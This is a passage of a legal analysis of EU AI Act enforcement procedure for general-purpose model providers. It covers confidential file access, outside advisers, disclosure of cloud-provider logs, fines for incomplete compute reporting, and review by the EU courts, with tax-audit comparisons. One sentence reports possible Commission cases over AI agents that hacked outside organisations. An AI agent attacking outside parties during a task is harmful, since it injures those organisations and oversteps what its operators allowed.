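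Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argued that companies could use Article 78 to obstruct regulators, and that the Act had no procedure for disclosing secrets safely. The first point seems overstated for model providers, who cannot refuse a proper request on grounds of trade secrecy. The second was fair in 2025, but the procedural regulation has since introduced much of what was missing.

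The EU courts do not let companies decide for themselves what counts as a secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a phone company had turned a customer down after an automated credit check, and the credit agency said details of its method were trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that the agency had to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) uses the case as a model for the AI Act. Articles 8 and 9 of the procedural regulation work similarly, because companies mark their secrets and the Commission decides which markings to accept.

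### Marking and redacting secrets

Article 9 covers documents that the Commission obtains for a fining case. The Commission must tell whoever supplied a document that the accused developer may get access to it. The Commission can then require suppliers to mark the parts they consider secret and say who should not see them.

The Commission can also set a deadline for the supplier to provide:

- reasons for each claim of secrecy
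- a non-confidential version, with the secrets clearly redacted
- a short description of each redacted passage that does not reveal the secret

If the supplier does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. According to PYMNTS, a business news company, preparing non-confidential versions is often arduous in competition cases. For a log with millions of rows, the supplier could redact whole columns, but it would still have to describe them specifically enough for the developer to know what is missing, for example as "hours used by another customer" rather than "technical data".

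The Commission may reject a confidentiality marking because the information is not confidential or because there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. It then tells the supplier that it will disclose the information unless the supplier objects within one week. If the supplier objects, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least one week after notification. The delay gives the supplier a chance to challenge the decision in court, an opportunity the Court of Justice required in a competition case, *AKZO Chemie* (53/85, 1986). A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision, so the supplier would also have to ask the court to suspend it.

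### Who may read the file

The developer has no right to see the file until the Commission sends its preliminary findings. After that, access depends on who is reading.

| Material | Developer's own staff | Named outside advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents mentioned in the preliminary findings | Yes, with secrets redacted | Yes, normally in full |
| Other documents from companies and individuals | Only if the Commission provides a redacted version | Yes, normally in full |
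| Internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel and national authorities | No | No |

The outside advisers can be lawyers, economists or technical experts. The developer gives their names to the Commission in advance, and none of them may work for the developer on the date the Commission sets the terms of disclosure. This rule excludes the developer's in-house lawyers and engineers.

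Advisers may not pass on what they read to anyone who has not signed the terms. They may use the documents only in this case and in related proceedings under the AI Act. For example, if a cloud company's log showed that the company had overcharged the developer, the lawyers could not use the log in a lawsuit over the bill.

If an adviser takes a job with the developer or another company in the same market during the investigation or within three years of its end, the adviser and the developer must promptly inform the Commission. The adviser must also assure the Commission that they no longer have access to the secret documents. The rule does not forbid such a move, which is sensible in a field with so few specialists. But the regulation sets no penalty for an adviser who breaks the terms, so the owner of the secret would probably have to rely on trade-secret law or professional discipline.

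In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold or partly redact a document, even from outside advisers, if the likely harm to whoever supplied it outweighs its importance for the defence. A plan of a data centre's security systems might qualify. Under Article 8(11), the Commission may also provide redacted documents instead of full access, to avoid disproportionate delay or administrative burden. This exception could matter more, because large logs are almost always burdensome.

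A report by the Commission's own compute expert should not count as an internal document. In competition cases, the Commission's 2005 notice on access to the file gives the accused company access to the results and methodology of commissioned studies. In *United Parcel Service* (C-265/17 P, 2019), the Commission had blocked a merger using an economic model that it had changed without showing UPS the final version. The Court of Justice confirmed that the decision was invalid, and UPS needed to show only a slight chance that it could have defended itself better. A developer could make the same argument if the Commission withheld the formula or the utilisation figure it used to calculate its compute total.

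### When the evidence comes from a cloud company

Suppose the developer in the worked example has convinced the Commission that the disputed jobs in its own logs were failed experiments, which leaves a total of 8.1×10^24 FLOP. A cloud company then volunteers records of a second cluster, where the developer rented 1,000 H100s for 60 days to generate synthetic data for the model. At 38% utilisation, those 1.44 million chip-hours come to about 1.95×10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to just over 10^25.

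However, the cloud company sometimes lent idle chips from this cluster to other customers. If those customers used more than about 35,000 of the chip-hours, or 2.5%, the model is below the threshold. The log lists the loans, but the cloud company has redacted those entries to protect the customers.

The developer's engineers can probably see most of the log, because the cloud company would have little reason to redact job names, start times and chip counts that the developer already knows. But the engineers cannot check the 35,000 hours without the missing rows. Suppliers in competition cases often replace a secret number with a range, but a range of 20,000 to 50,000 hours would be useless here because the threshold lies inside it.

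The outside experts can read the missing rows, add up the hours and put the result in a confidential annex to the developer's reply. The developer's own managers can't read the annex. The experts have difficulty interpreting the entries, because a status code might show that a machine was on loan or only that it was restarting. They can ask the engineers what such codes usually mean, but only if the question doesn't reveal what the log contains.

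The outside advisers have one week after getting access to ask the Commission for a non-confidential version that the developer may read, or for permission to add more outside advisers. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, if the extra access is "indispensable" to the right to be heard. It first asks the cloud company for consent. If the company refuses, the Commission sets the terms itself by decision.

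In the example, the advisers could ask for a version that replaces each customer's name with a letter but keeps the hours and status codes. The Commission should probably grant this, since a few of those rows determine whether the model passes the threshold and the letters reveal little about anyone's business. But the advisers would have to find the problem quickly, because the regulation itself sets the one-week limit and the rule on extensions covers only deadlines that the Commission sets.

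Admitting one of the developer's current engineers to the full log would be harder. Article 8(8) refers to extending access to "specified individuals or undertakings" without saying that they must be outsiders, but the paragraphs around it mention only outside advisers. Hiring a former engineer who ran the developer's clusters looks more promising. They can serve as an outside expert if they have already left and their position is not comparable to an employee's, as a full-time consultant's might be.

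### How much access a fair hearing requires

No EU court seems to have ruled on these rules yet. They draw on two tools that competition law has used for longer, data rooms and confidentiality rings. The European Commission's *Data rooms and confidentiality rings* describes a data room as an exceptional way to let a limited number of people examine documents under restrictions. In a confidentiality ring, the companies involved negotiate who may see what, which reduces the need for redacted versions. Article 8 resembles a ring, except that the Commission sets the terms.

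CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, considered the March 2026 draft far too open. It warned that the file could include source code and other highly sensitive secrets, and wanted access only on a need-to-know basis. It also objected that the Commission had too much discretion over redactions and that one week was too short to contest many disclosures at once. The final regulation keeps both the discretion and the one-week limit.

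The complaint about time is reasonable. A cloud company might have to check thousands of entries and consult several customers within the week. An extra week or two would hardly affect an investigation that may last years, although longer disputes over secrecy cause problems too. In June 2026 a General Court judge, Johannes Laitenberger, said that confidentiality questions still unduly delay competition appeals (Hirst, 2026).

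CCIA Europe's description of the problem as "third-party access" is less convincing. Article 8 gives access only to the accused developer and its advisers, and the public is unlikely to get the logs. A document published by the European Ombudsman shows that the Commission refused public access to a document from its Digital Services Act case against X, citing a general presumption of confidentiality borrowed from competition law. The risk is real when the cloud company is a rival of the accused developer, but the limits on the outside advisers are meant for that situation.

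The argument for wide disclosure starts from the fact that the Commission both investigates and makes the first decision. In *Hercules* (T-7/89, 1991), the General Court held that a company accused of joining a cartel should see the documents that help it as well as those that harm it, apart from business secrets, internal documents and other confidential information. In an earlier *Solvay* case (T-30/91, 1995), it added that the Commission cannot alone decide which documents are useful for the defence. A need-to-know rule would again let the Commission decide this alone. In the example, an official might see no reason to disclose a list of loans to other customers, even though the list could win the case for the developer.

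Case law on data rooms and confidentiality rings suggests that restricted access can be lawful, but it does not settle whether Article 8 goes far enough. Gauci cites *RegioJet* (C-57/21, 2023), in which the Court of Justice accepted that national courts may use such arrangements when ordering disclosure. That was a damages lawsuit, but a company facing a large fine can expect stronger protection. The data room in *Meta Platforms Ireland* restricted the Commission's officials, not an accused company's advisers, so that case offers only indirect support.

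A British case shows how restrictions can go too far. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competition Appeal Tribunal rules that use of data rooms is lawful* (2013) describes a dispute between hospitals and the UK's competition authority. The authority let only three outside advisers into its data room, on two days, and barred them from copying confidential data or taking notes away. The tribunal accepted data rooms in principle but criticised these conditions. The ruling does not bind EU courts, but similar conditions would hinder an expert analysing a cluster log at least as much.

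English courts also use a more flexible arrangement. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Order of the Chair (Confidentiality Ring)* (2025), from litigation over truck prices, distinguishes an inner ring from an outer one. The inner ring is limited to outside advisers, while an outer ring commonly lets some named employees see less sensitive material. The Commission could partly replicate this by giving the developer's engineers a lightly redacted log and the experts the full version.

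Article 8 will probably satisfy the right to be heard in most compute cases, since outside experts can normally examine the whole file and ask for more to be shared. It is most open to challenge if the Commission provides only redacted logs under Article 8(11), or refuses a fuller version when the missing rows decide the result. What the company must show would depend on what was withheld. In *Aalborg Portland*, the cement cartel case, the Court of Justice held that a company denied a document in its favour need only show that the document could have been useful to its defence. If the Commission relies on a document it did not disclose, the company must show that the result would have been different without it. That would be easy in the example, because the Commission has no case without the cloud company's log.

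### Protecting informants

Redacting the name of a person who supplies evidence may not be enough to protect them. An exported log can include the username of whoever exported it, and if only three engineers could search the database, the developer may be able to guess which one did. The Commission's lawyers would have to check for such clues before showing the file to anyone.

Disclosing evidence to a company can reveal who supplied it. In the 1970s, Stanley Adams, an employee of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave internal documents to the European Commission. The Commission later passed copies to the company, which helped it identify Adams, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In *Adams* (145/83, 1985), the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to compensate him for half of the damage, because he had also been careless. In *BPB Industries* (C-310/93 P, 1995), the Court accepted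 that the Commission could refuse to show a dominant company letters from customers it might retaliate against.

Companies that build on a developer's model have similar reasons to fear retaliation. In April 2026, Uuk warned that a developer could charge a complainant more for the model or cut off its access, and asked the Commission to treat complainants' identities as confidential by default. The final regulation's confidentiality rules do not mention complainants' identities, though the phrase "other confidential information" is broad enough to include them.

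The issue has come up again in a separate draft on AI *systems*. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported that the Commission published the draft on 12 October and planned to adopt it before the end of the year. The draft also limits access to the file to outside advisers. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the safeguards for file access but called for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Any change to the draft would apply only to cases about systems such as chatbots, so it would not protect someone who supplied records in a case about a model's training compute.

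### Ways to disclose less

Article 8 allows the Commission to show documents electronically or at its own premises. For compute logs, on-site review would work best if the experts could run their own searches on the full data and take away the totals after the Commission checked them for secrets. In the example, they could leave with the number of hours on loan but not the customers' names. They would need suitable software, enough time and permission to keep notes. On-site review reduces the risk of leaks, but it doesn't help the engineers unless the Commission also lets them see the results.

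Cryptography could reduce disclosure further. In a Pedersen commitment, a technique from 1991, a company seals a number x by publishing

C = g^x · h^r,

where g and h are fixed public values and r is a random number that the company keeps secret. Others cannot work out x from C, and the company cannot later pretend that it sealed a different number. If a cloud company seals the hours of each loan separately, anyone can multiply the sealed values:

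C₁ · C₂ = g^(x₁ + x₂) · h^(r₁ + r₂).

The product of the sealed values is a sealed version of the total hours. The company can reveal only the total of the hours and the total of the random numbers, and the developer can check both against the sealed values. If the total were 41,000 hours, the developer would know that its model was below the threshold without learning how much any single customer had used. The company would also have to prove that no sealed entry was negative, because a negative entry could cancel out real hours.

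This would add little if the Commission and the outside experts already had the log, since they could add up the entries themselves. It would be more useful before a case begins. A cloud company that refuses to hand over its log might agree to prove a total, and the AI Office could then decide whether to investigate further. Proving a total also takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof of a whole training run.

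A proof of this kind shows only that the total matches the sealed entries. If the company recorded a restarting machine as a loan, or attributed one customer's hours to another, the proof would still be valid. Nor can the proof show what a job was for. A developer accused on the basis of that total could fairly insist that someone on its side read the entries behind it, so the Commission would still need the outside advisers.

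## Preliminary findings, fines and review by the EU courts

Suppose that in February 2027 the AI Office asks the developer in the worked example for its model's cumulative training compute. The developer answers 8.1×10^24 FLOP without mentioning that this excludes the jobs that generated synthetic data. An expert later puts the total at 1.03×10^25 FLOP, just over the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission could then fine the developer for failing to notify the model and for giving an incomplete answer, but only after following the procedure in Article 101 of the AI Act and the procedural regulation.

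No provider seems to have faced formal proceedings by 6 December 2026. On that date, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, over the AI agents that hacked outside organisations. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The cases would test the fining procedure but probably not the rules on compute.

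### Opening a case

Article 5 of the European Commission's procedural regulation lets the Commission open proceedings when it is considering a fine. The article sets no minimum level of suspicion and no deadline for the next step. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office has called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool, so proceedings would probably open after months of discussion.

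Opening a case gives the Commission no new powers to collect evidence, and the developer can't see the file until the Commission sends its preliminary findings. The AI Act does not list what these must contain, but in competition cases the equivalent document has to set out the essential facts, the evidence and the legal reasoning. In the example, the findings should state the total, the assumed chip utilisation, and which jobs the Commission counted and why. If the Commission later decided to rely on a different set of jobs, it would have to let the developer comment on those too.

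### The developer's reply

The Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing, and may ignore anything that arrives late. The March 2026 draft allowed only 14 days, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

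Three weeks is very short for a dispute about cluster logs. The developer's outside experts cannot start on the full file until the Commission sets the terms of disclosure. If that takes ten days, they have 11 days left to check the compute count. General Electric, in a much simpler case about wrong information in a merger filing, initially had eight weeks. The developer can ask for an extension if it gives its reasons before the deadline, and in a compute case it should probably do so at once.

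The page limit is less of a problem. The reply may run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they only present evidence and are proportionate, so the developer could attach its own expert's calculations. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive the limit in complex cases, but the final regulation contains no waiver. A developer should still be able to explain 2.2×10^24 disputed FLOP in 50 pages. A careless explanation is a greater danger, because the reply must itself be correct, complete and not misleading.

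### One institution in three roles

The Commission investigates the developer, accuses it and decides whether to fine it. The Court of Justice accepted this arrangement for competition law in *Schindler* (C-501/11 P, 2013), a case about a cartel of lift makers. It held that the Commission may impose fines even though it is not an independent court, because judges can fully review its decisions.

Competition procedure has some internal checks that the AI procedure lacks. A hearing officer, who is independent of the investigators, handles complaints about procedural rights and checks that the draft decision covers only accusations the company had a chance to answer. The company can also demand an oral hearing. General Electric declined one, and the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* in its case explains that most of the officials involved in the decision would have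 attended, including people from outside the case team.

The AI procedural regulation provides for neither a hearing officer nor an oral hearing. Article 101 gives developers "an opportunity to be heard", which the regulation treats as a right to reply in writing. EU law does not generally require more, so a court would probably accept this. But an oral hearing would be useful in a compute case, where the answer may depend on what an engineer meant by a job name. The developer can ask for a meeting, but the Commission does not have to agree.

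The Commission can drop allegations after a hearing. It initially accused the chemical companies Merck and Sigma-Aldrich of giving it wrong information about their merger. It dropped its allegations against Merck after hearings in 2020, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

Merger law also requires the Commission to consult a committee of national authorities before it imposes a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act only requires the Commission to inform the AI Board, as appropriate, after imposing one.

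A developer might object that the officials who wrote the information request should not judge whether the answer was complete. General Electric made a similar argument, because almost the same team had handled its merger and the case about its false statements. The hearing officer rejected it, reasoning that bias in the team would not by itself invalidate the decision because the commissioners decide collectively, after the Legal Service and other departments have reviewed the case. The Commission had also asked a panel from outside the team to review the case. Most of this answer would apply to an AI case, but the developer could fairly point out that the hearing officer was one of the checks.

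### Commitments, closing and reopening

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk can seek to settle by offering commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This option is poorly suited to a compute dispute because a developer that denies crossing the threshold would have to act as if its model carried systemic risk, and a promise to keep better records of its computing jobs is not a measure to reduce such a risk. Commitments made under Article 93 or in a code of practice can still lower a fine.

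Competition officials have offered companies lower fines for admitting that they gave wrong information. The AI regulation has no such procedure, but it does not seem to prevent the Commission from setting lower fines for companies that cooperate.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, the provider may comment before it does so. The Commission can reopen a closed case if, for example, it relied on incomplete information, the developer broke a binding commitment or the model's systemic risks changed significantly. In the worked example, the Commission might close the case because the developer had shown that the disputed jobs were failed experiments, then reopen it when a catalogue entry linked their output to the released model.

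CCIA Europe wanted to limit reopening to cases with significant new evidence. The final list only gives examples, so the Commission can also reopen cases on other grounds. The limitation period protects developers more firmly.

### How long the Commission has

The five-year time limit on fines runs from the date of the conduct. The Commission treats supplying false information as an infringement committed at a single moment, as it did in the General Electric case. So if the developer in the example sent its incomplete answer on 1 February 2027, the period would run until early February 2032.

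Any step the Commission takes to investigate the conduct restarts the five-year limitation period. If it opened proceedings in September 2027 and took no further step, it would have until September 2032 to impose a fine. The total time cannot normally exceed twice the limitation period, so the Commission could not normally impose the fine after early February 2037, however many requests it had sent. Time a decision spends before the EU courts does not count, so a case can last longer than ten years.

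The five years would probably run differently for the missed notification, because for continuing conduct they begin only when the conduct stops. A developer that never notifies may be committing the infringement for as long as its duty to notify lasts, so an old model could remain a legal risk for many years.

CCIA Europe asked the Commission to list every step that restarts the limitation period, and to have those steps pause the period instead. The Commission did neither. The five-year period is longer than the three years the Commission had in the General Electric case. The extra time may help in disputes over training compute, because evidence about a cluster can surface late.

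Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Steps to enforce payment restart that period.

### The dispute over interim measures

Before it opens proceedings, the Commission may order urgent interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. CCIA Europe objected to this power while the regulation was still a draft. It argued that the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance rules allow such orders only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create a power missing from the law it implements. It added that an order against one model could disrupt many products built on it, and might be impossible to carry out for an open-source model that others have already downloaded.

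The final text keeps the power, but the legal objection to it is serious. Article 101(6) authorises the Commission to adopt detailed rules for proceedings that may lead to a fine, but these measures come before any such proceedings. In *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13, 2014), a case about a European job-seekers' network, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it. EU legislators could also have granted this power expressly, as they did in the Digital Services Act.

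The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care* (792/79 R, 1980). The competition rules of the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them when they were indispensable to its work. The Commission could add that Article 93 already lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A court might accept this argument in a real emergency, but CCIA Europe's reading of the text is better.

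CCIA Europe also objected that providers have no right to be heard before such an order, and the final article does not add one. However, the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people and companies a right to be heard before measures that would adversely affect them, and *Camera Care* also required the usual safeguards, so the Commission would be unwise to issue an order without hearing the provider.

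A dispute over training compute would rarely justify an interim order. A compute total 3% above the threshold does not show that a model is about to harm anyone, so the Commission would need separate evidence of danger.

### How large the fine can be

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to

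0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines for model providers at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is €9 million, so the cap is €15 million. The €15 million cap applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million, and it can be much more than 3% of a small company's turnover. The Act gives small companies the lower of two caps for infringements involving AI systems, but Article 101 has no such rule for model providers.

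The same cap applies to a developer that breaks its main duties, refuses access to its model, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Other EU laws treat false information more leniently:

| Law | Cap for breaking the main duties | Cap for false information | False information, €20 billion turnover | False information, €300 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model providers | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million | €600 million | €15 million |
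| Competition and merger law | 10% | 1% | €200 million | €3 million |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | 1% | €200 million | €3 million |

The AI Act sets a lower cap, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for a company that gives false information to a national authority about an AI system. The higher cap for model providers makes some sense for compute, since the Commission depends heavily on what developers tell it. It also means a developer could in theory be fined as much for a misleading answer as for ignoring its safety duties.

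These fines are maximums, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. If the Commission follows its usual approach, it will base the cap on turnover in the financial year before the decision. It used General Electric's 2018 turnover to cap a fine for a form the company had filed in January 2017. A developer's cap would therefore triple if its sales tripled during a long investigation. Under competition law, the cap also applies separately to each infringement, and the Commission might do the same with a missed notification and an incomplete answer.

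Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which in competition law let the Commission charge a company for each day it withholds information. But the article only explains how to set the amount and does not clearly give the Commission the power to impose the payments. Without that power, the Commission could fine a developer for withholding its logs but could not add a daily charge until the developer produced them.

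### What companies have paid for wrong information

The Commission has fined three companies for giving it wrong information under the current merger rules, which date from 2004. In each case the Commission depended on a company's account of its own technology, though none of the cases involved compute.

When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it said it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to Facebook identities. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), the matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and Facebook staff knew it. The Commission found two infringements, one in the merger form and one in a reply to an information request, and concluded that Facebook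 had been at least negligent. Facebook admitted the infringements and gave up its rights to see the file and have a hearing, which reduced the fine. The Commission reached its decision only five months after its formal accusation.

General Electric contested its case for longer. When it notified the European Commission of its purchase of the turbine-blade maker LM Wind Power in January 2017, it wrote that it had no offshore wind turbine in development more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. It was already offering a 12-megawatt turbine to customers, and one of them told the Commission. General Electric called the errors minor and inadvertent, and pointed to other letters in which it had mentioned the project. The Commission's *Case M.8436* (2019) rejected this defence, found negligence and imposed a fine of €52 million.

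The Commission had earlier offered General Electric a reduced range of fines if it cooperated, but the company declined. The final fine was well below the bottom of that range, mainly because the Commission no longer took into account the effect on a second merger investigation. The Commission had also dropped its suggestion that the company might have acted intentionally. An early settlement will not necessarily be cheaper for a developer, though one case is weak evidence that refusing to settle lowers the fine.

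Sigma-Aldrich paid the least, €7.5 million. It had agreed to sell part of its business to get its merger with Merck approved, but did not tell the Commission about iCap, a closely related innovation project. A complaint from a third party revealed the omission, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2021). The Commission found three infringements, including omissions in replies to two information requests. The European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* (2021) describes the fault as intentional or negligent, without specifying which. The Commission imposed the fine nearly four years after opening the investigation.

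In all three cases the Commission learned the truth from a customer, a complainant or a public announcement, not by testing the companies' statements. In a compute dispute, the source would probably be an engineer or a cloud company. The Facebook and General Electric cases also show that a company can be fined for giving wrong information even if the correct information would not have changed the result.

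These amounts suggest that a fine near the maximum is unlikely. General Electric paid about 0.05% of its €103 billion turnover, and Facebook paid roughly 0.44% of its 2016 revenue of about €25 billion. At those rates, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would pay between €10 million and €88 million. The AI Act's cap is three times as high as the cap in those cases, so a fine set at the same share of the cap would be about €30 million to €264 million. This is only a rough guide, since the Commission has published no method for calculating AI fines.

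### What the judges can review

The developer can challenge the decision before the General Court within two months and ten days of receiving it. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

The judges would check the number of chips and their running time as ordinary facts. They would decide for themselves whether discarded synthetic data counts under the AI Act, since that is a question of law. Estimating the chips' average utilisation is more of a technical judgment, and in *Microsoft* (T-201/04, 2007) the General Court said it looks only for manifest errors in complex technical assessments.

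Even then, the Commission's discretion is limited. In *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice required judges to check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the Commission's conclusion. In *Chalkor* (C-386/10 P, 2011), a copper-pipe cartel case, it added that judges may not rely on the Commission's discretion to avoid an in-depth review. A court would therefore probably examine the choice between 37% and 38% utilisation closely, because the finding of an infringement could depend on it.

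When judges review legality, they can uphold the decision or annul all or part of it, but they cannot uphold it for reasons the Commission did not give. Suppose the Commission counted the disputed jobs because it believed the developer had trained on their output, and the judges found no proof of this. They could not uphold the decision on the ground that the jobs counted for some other reason. The Commission would have to adopt a new decision, if it still had time.

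The courts have more freedom over the fine. Article 101(5) gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction", so the judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine and replace the Commission's assessment with their own. In *Galp* (C-603/13 P, 2016), the Court of Justice held that this power covers only the amount of the fine, not the infringement. If the General Court upheld the finding about the incomplete answer but annulled the one about the missed notification, it could set a new fine for the incomplete answer alone, but it could not find the developer liable for something the Commission had not established.

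The EU courts reduce fines more often than they increase them, but an appeal can lead to a higher fine. In *BASF* (T-101/05, 2007), the General Court raised a cartel fine by €54,000, to just over €35 million. *Altice* (T-425/18, 2021), a closer parallel, concerned a telecoms company that had carried out a merger too early. The General Court cut the part of the fine for late notification by 10%, partly because Altice had told the Commission about the deal on its own initiative. A developer that had openly discussed its compute estimate with the AI Office before the deadline could ask for a similar reduction.

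Court review also partly compensates for the short deadlines earlier in the procedure. In *Knauf Gips* (C-407/08 P, 2010), the Court of Justice held that a company may contest facts in court that it did not dispute before the Commission. A developer that could not finish its log analysis within 21 days could therefore present it to the General Court, although it would be better to persuade the Commission first.

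### Experts appointed by the court

Both sides can submit expert reports, and judges can commission their own, though they rarely do so in competition cases. The Court of Justice did so in *Ahlström* (C-89/85, 1993), where the Commission had inferred from similar price announcements that wood-pulp producers were coordinating their prices. The independent experts studied the market and found that its normal workings were a more plausible explanation for the announcements, and the Court annulled that part of the Commission's decision.

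A dispute over 2.2×10^24 FLOP would be a good case for appointing a court expert. The two sides may have calculated different totals from the same logs, and the Commission's expert worked for one of them. A court expert could repeat the calculation with both utilisation figures and examine a sample of the disputed jobs.

### Paying while the case continues

A court challenge does not suspend the decision, so the developer normally has to pay the fine provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. General Electric had three months to pay, after which it would have owed interest at the European Central Bank's main rate plus 3.5 percentage points.

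The developer can ask the president of the General Court to suspend the decision. It must show a serious argument on the merits and a risk of serious, irreparable harm before the final judgment, and the president also weighs the other interests involved. Financial loss alone seldom counts as irreparable, because the Commission can repay the money. A developer might have a better chance of suspending a designation that required it to reveal secrets, but two cases under the EU's platform laws suggest that this would also be hard. In February 2024, ByteDance failed to suspend its designation as a gatekeeper, partly because it had not shown that compliance would expose its confidential information. Amazon persuaded the president to suspend a duty to publish data about advertisements, but in March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the order (C-639/23 P(R)), finding that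 the public interest outweighed the likely harm to Amazon.

### How long a final judgment takes

Court cases vary widely in length. The General Court decided ByteDance's challenge in eight months under an expedited procedure, but took a little over two years to rule on Zalando's challenge over user numbers. Challenges to fines tend to take longer. The Commission fined Altice in April 2018, the General Court ruled in September 2021 and the Court of Justice gave the final judgment in November 2023. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and the annulment of that fine became final only in 2024, after the Court of Justice had sent the case back once.

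A compute case would probably take two to four years in the General Court and another one or two on appeal. If the Commission fined the developer in the example at the end of 2028, the final judgment would come between about 2032 and 2035. The developer could ask for the expedited procedure, but the General Court reserves it for urgent cases and expects short pleadings. The procedure would be difficult to use if the judges had to appoint an expert to read the logs.

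## How tax audits settle disputes over self-reported figures

Tax authorities face much the same problem as the AI Office. A company reports a figure, other records suggest a larger one, and the company knows most about the difference. But unlike the Commission under the AI Act, a tax authority can set a reasonable figure itself when a taxpayer's records are missing or unreliable. This estimated assessment stands unless the taxpayer shows that it is wrong.

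### From tax return to tribunal

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepts most income-tax returns as filed, according to its guide *Examination of Returns, Appeal Rights, and Claims for Refund* (2013). It picks some for audit at random and others because a computer program rates them as likely to need correction. It also compares returns with forms that employers and other payers file, and a mismatch can trigger an audit.

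The examiner asks for records and proposes changes, which most taxpayers accept. A taxpayer who disagrees can meet the examiner's supervisor or try mediation. Once the IRS sends a formal letter, the taxpayer has 30 days to take the dispute to Appeals, a separate office inside the IRS. If the dispute remains unresolved, the IRS sends a second letter, and the taxpayer has 90 days to petition the US Tax Court. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organisation within the IRS, the IRS cannot assess the extra tax before offering this chance to go to court unless the taxpayer consents.

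Value added tax in the United Kingdom follows a similar sequence. Businesses charge this tax on their sales and calculate what they owe in their own returns, usually every quarter. HMRC, the UK tax authority, can inspect the records and issue an assessment. The business can ask for a review by an HMRC officer who has not worked on the case, or appeal directly to the independent First-tier Tribunal.

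| Stage | US income tax | UK VAT | Training compute under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the underlying records | As long as they may matter for tax | Normally six years | No fixed period for job logs |
| Data from third parties | Many payers report automatically, and the IRS can summon others | HMRC can demand it, subject to safeguards | Cloud companies may volunteer it |
| Estimate by the authority | Yes | Yes | No express power |
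| Internal appeal | IRS Appeals | Review by another officer | None |
| First independent judges | Tax Court, before payment | First-tier Tribunal, normally after payment | General Court, with any fine normally payable or guaranteed meanwhile |

### Records and reconstructions

American companies know in advance what they must be able to show a tax auditor. The IRS's *Examination of Income* (2025), a manual for staff who audit small businesses and the self-employed, summarises the rules on electronic records. The records must let an examiner trace a figure on the return back to individual transactions. The company must also document its controls against unauthorised changes and provide the equipment and staff needed to read the files. Many companies with assets below $10 million are exempt.

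A similar rule for compute would require developers to keep the scheduler's database, link the declared total to each job, and provide an engineer who could explain what the fields mean.

The manual treats electronic records as generally less reliable than paper because they are easy to alter. It warns examiners about "zappers", programs that delete selected sales from a business's records. A developer could similarly delete selected jobs from a cluster log.

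Examiners start with direct evidence of particular items. If the books are missing, incomplete or irregular, they can reconstruct income indirectly, for example from bank deposits or units sold. The Journal of Accountancy traces this authority to section 446(b) of the tax code, which lets the IRS calculate income by another method when the taxpayer's method does not clearly reflect it. The IRS needs a reasonable indication of unreported income before it uses the more intrusive of these methods.

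Figures that a taxpayer has given to someone else can also be used against them. If a taxpayer reports much more income to their state than to the federal government, the IRS can use the state figure unless the taxpayer shows that it is wrong. Similarly, a developer that had told its investors about a larger training run than the one it reported would have to explain the difference.

### Best judgment in the United Kingdom

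Section 73(1) of the Value Added Tax Act 1994, reproduced by the magazine Tax Adviser, applies when a return is missing or appears incomplete or incorrect. It lets HMRC assess the VAT due "to the best of their judgment". The High Court explained the phrase in *Van Boeckel v Customs and Excise Commissioners* (1981). According to HMRC's *VAEC1420*, a page in its internal manual, the case established four principles:

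- HMRC does not have to do the taxpayer's work.
- It must act honestly.
- It must fairly consider all the material before it and reach a decision that is reasonable and not arbitrary.
- It must have some material on which to base its judgment.

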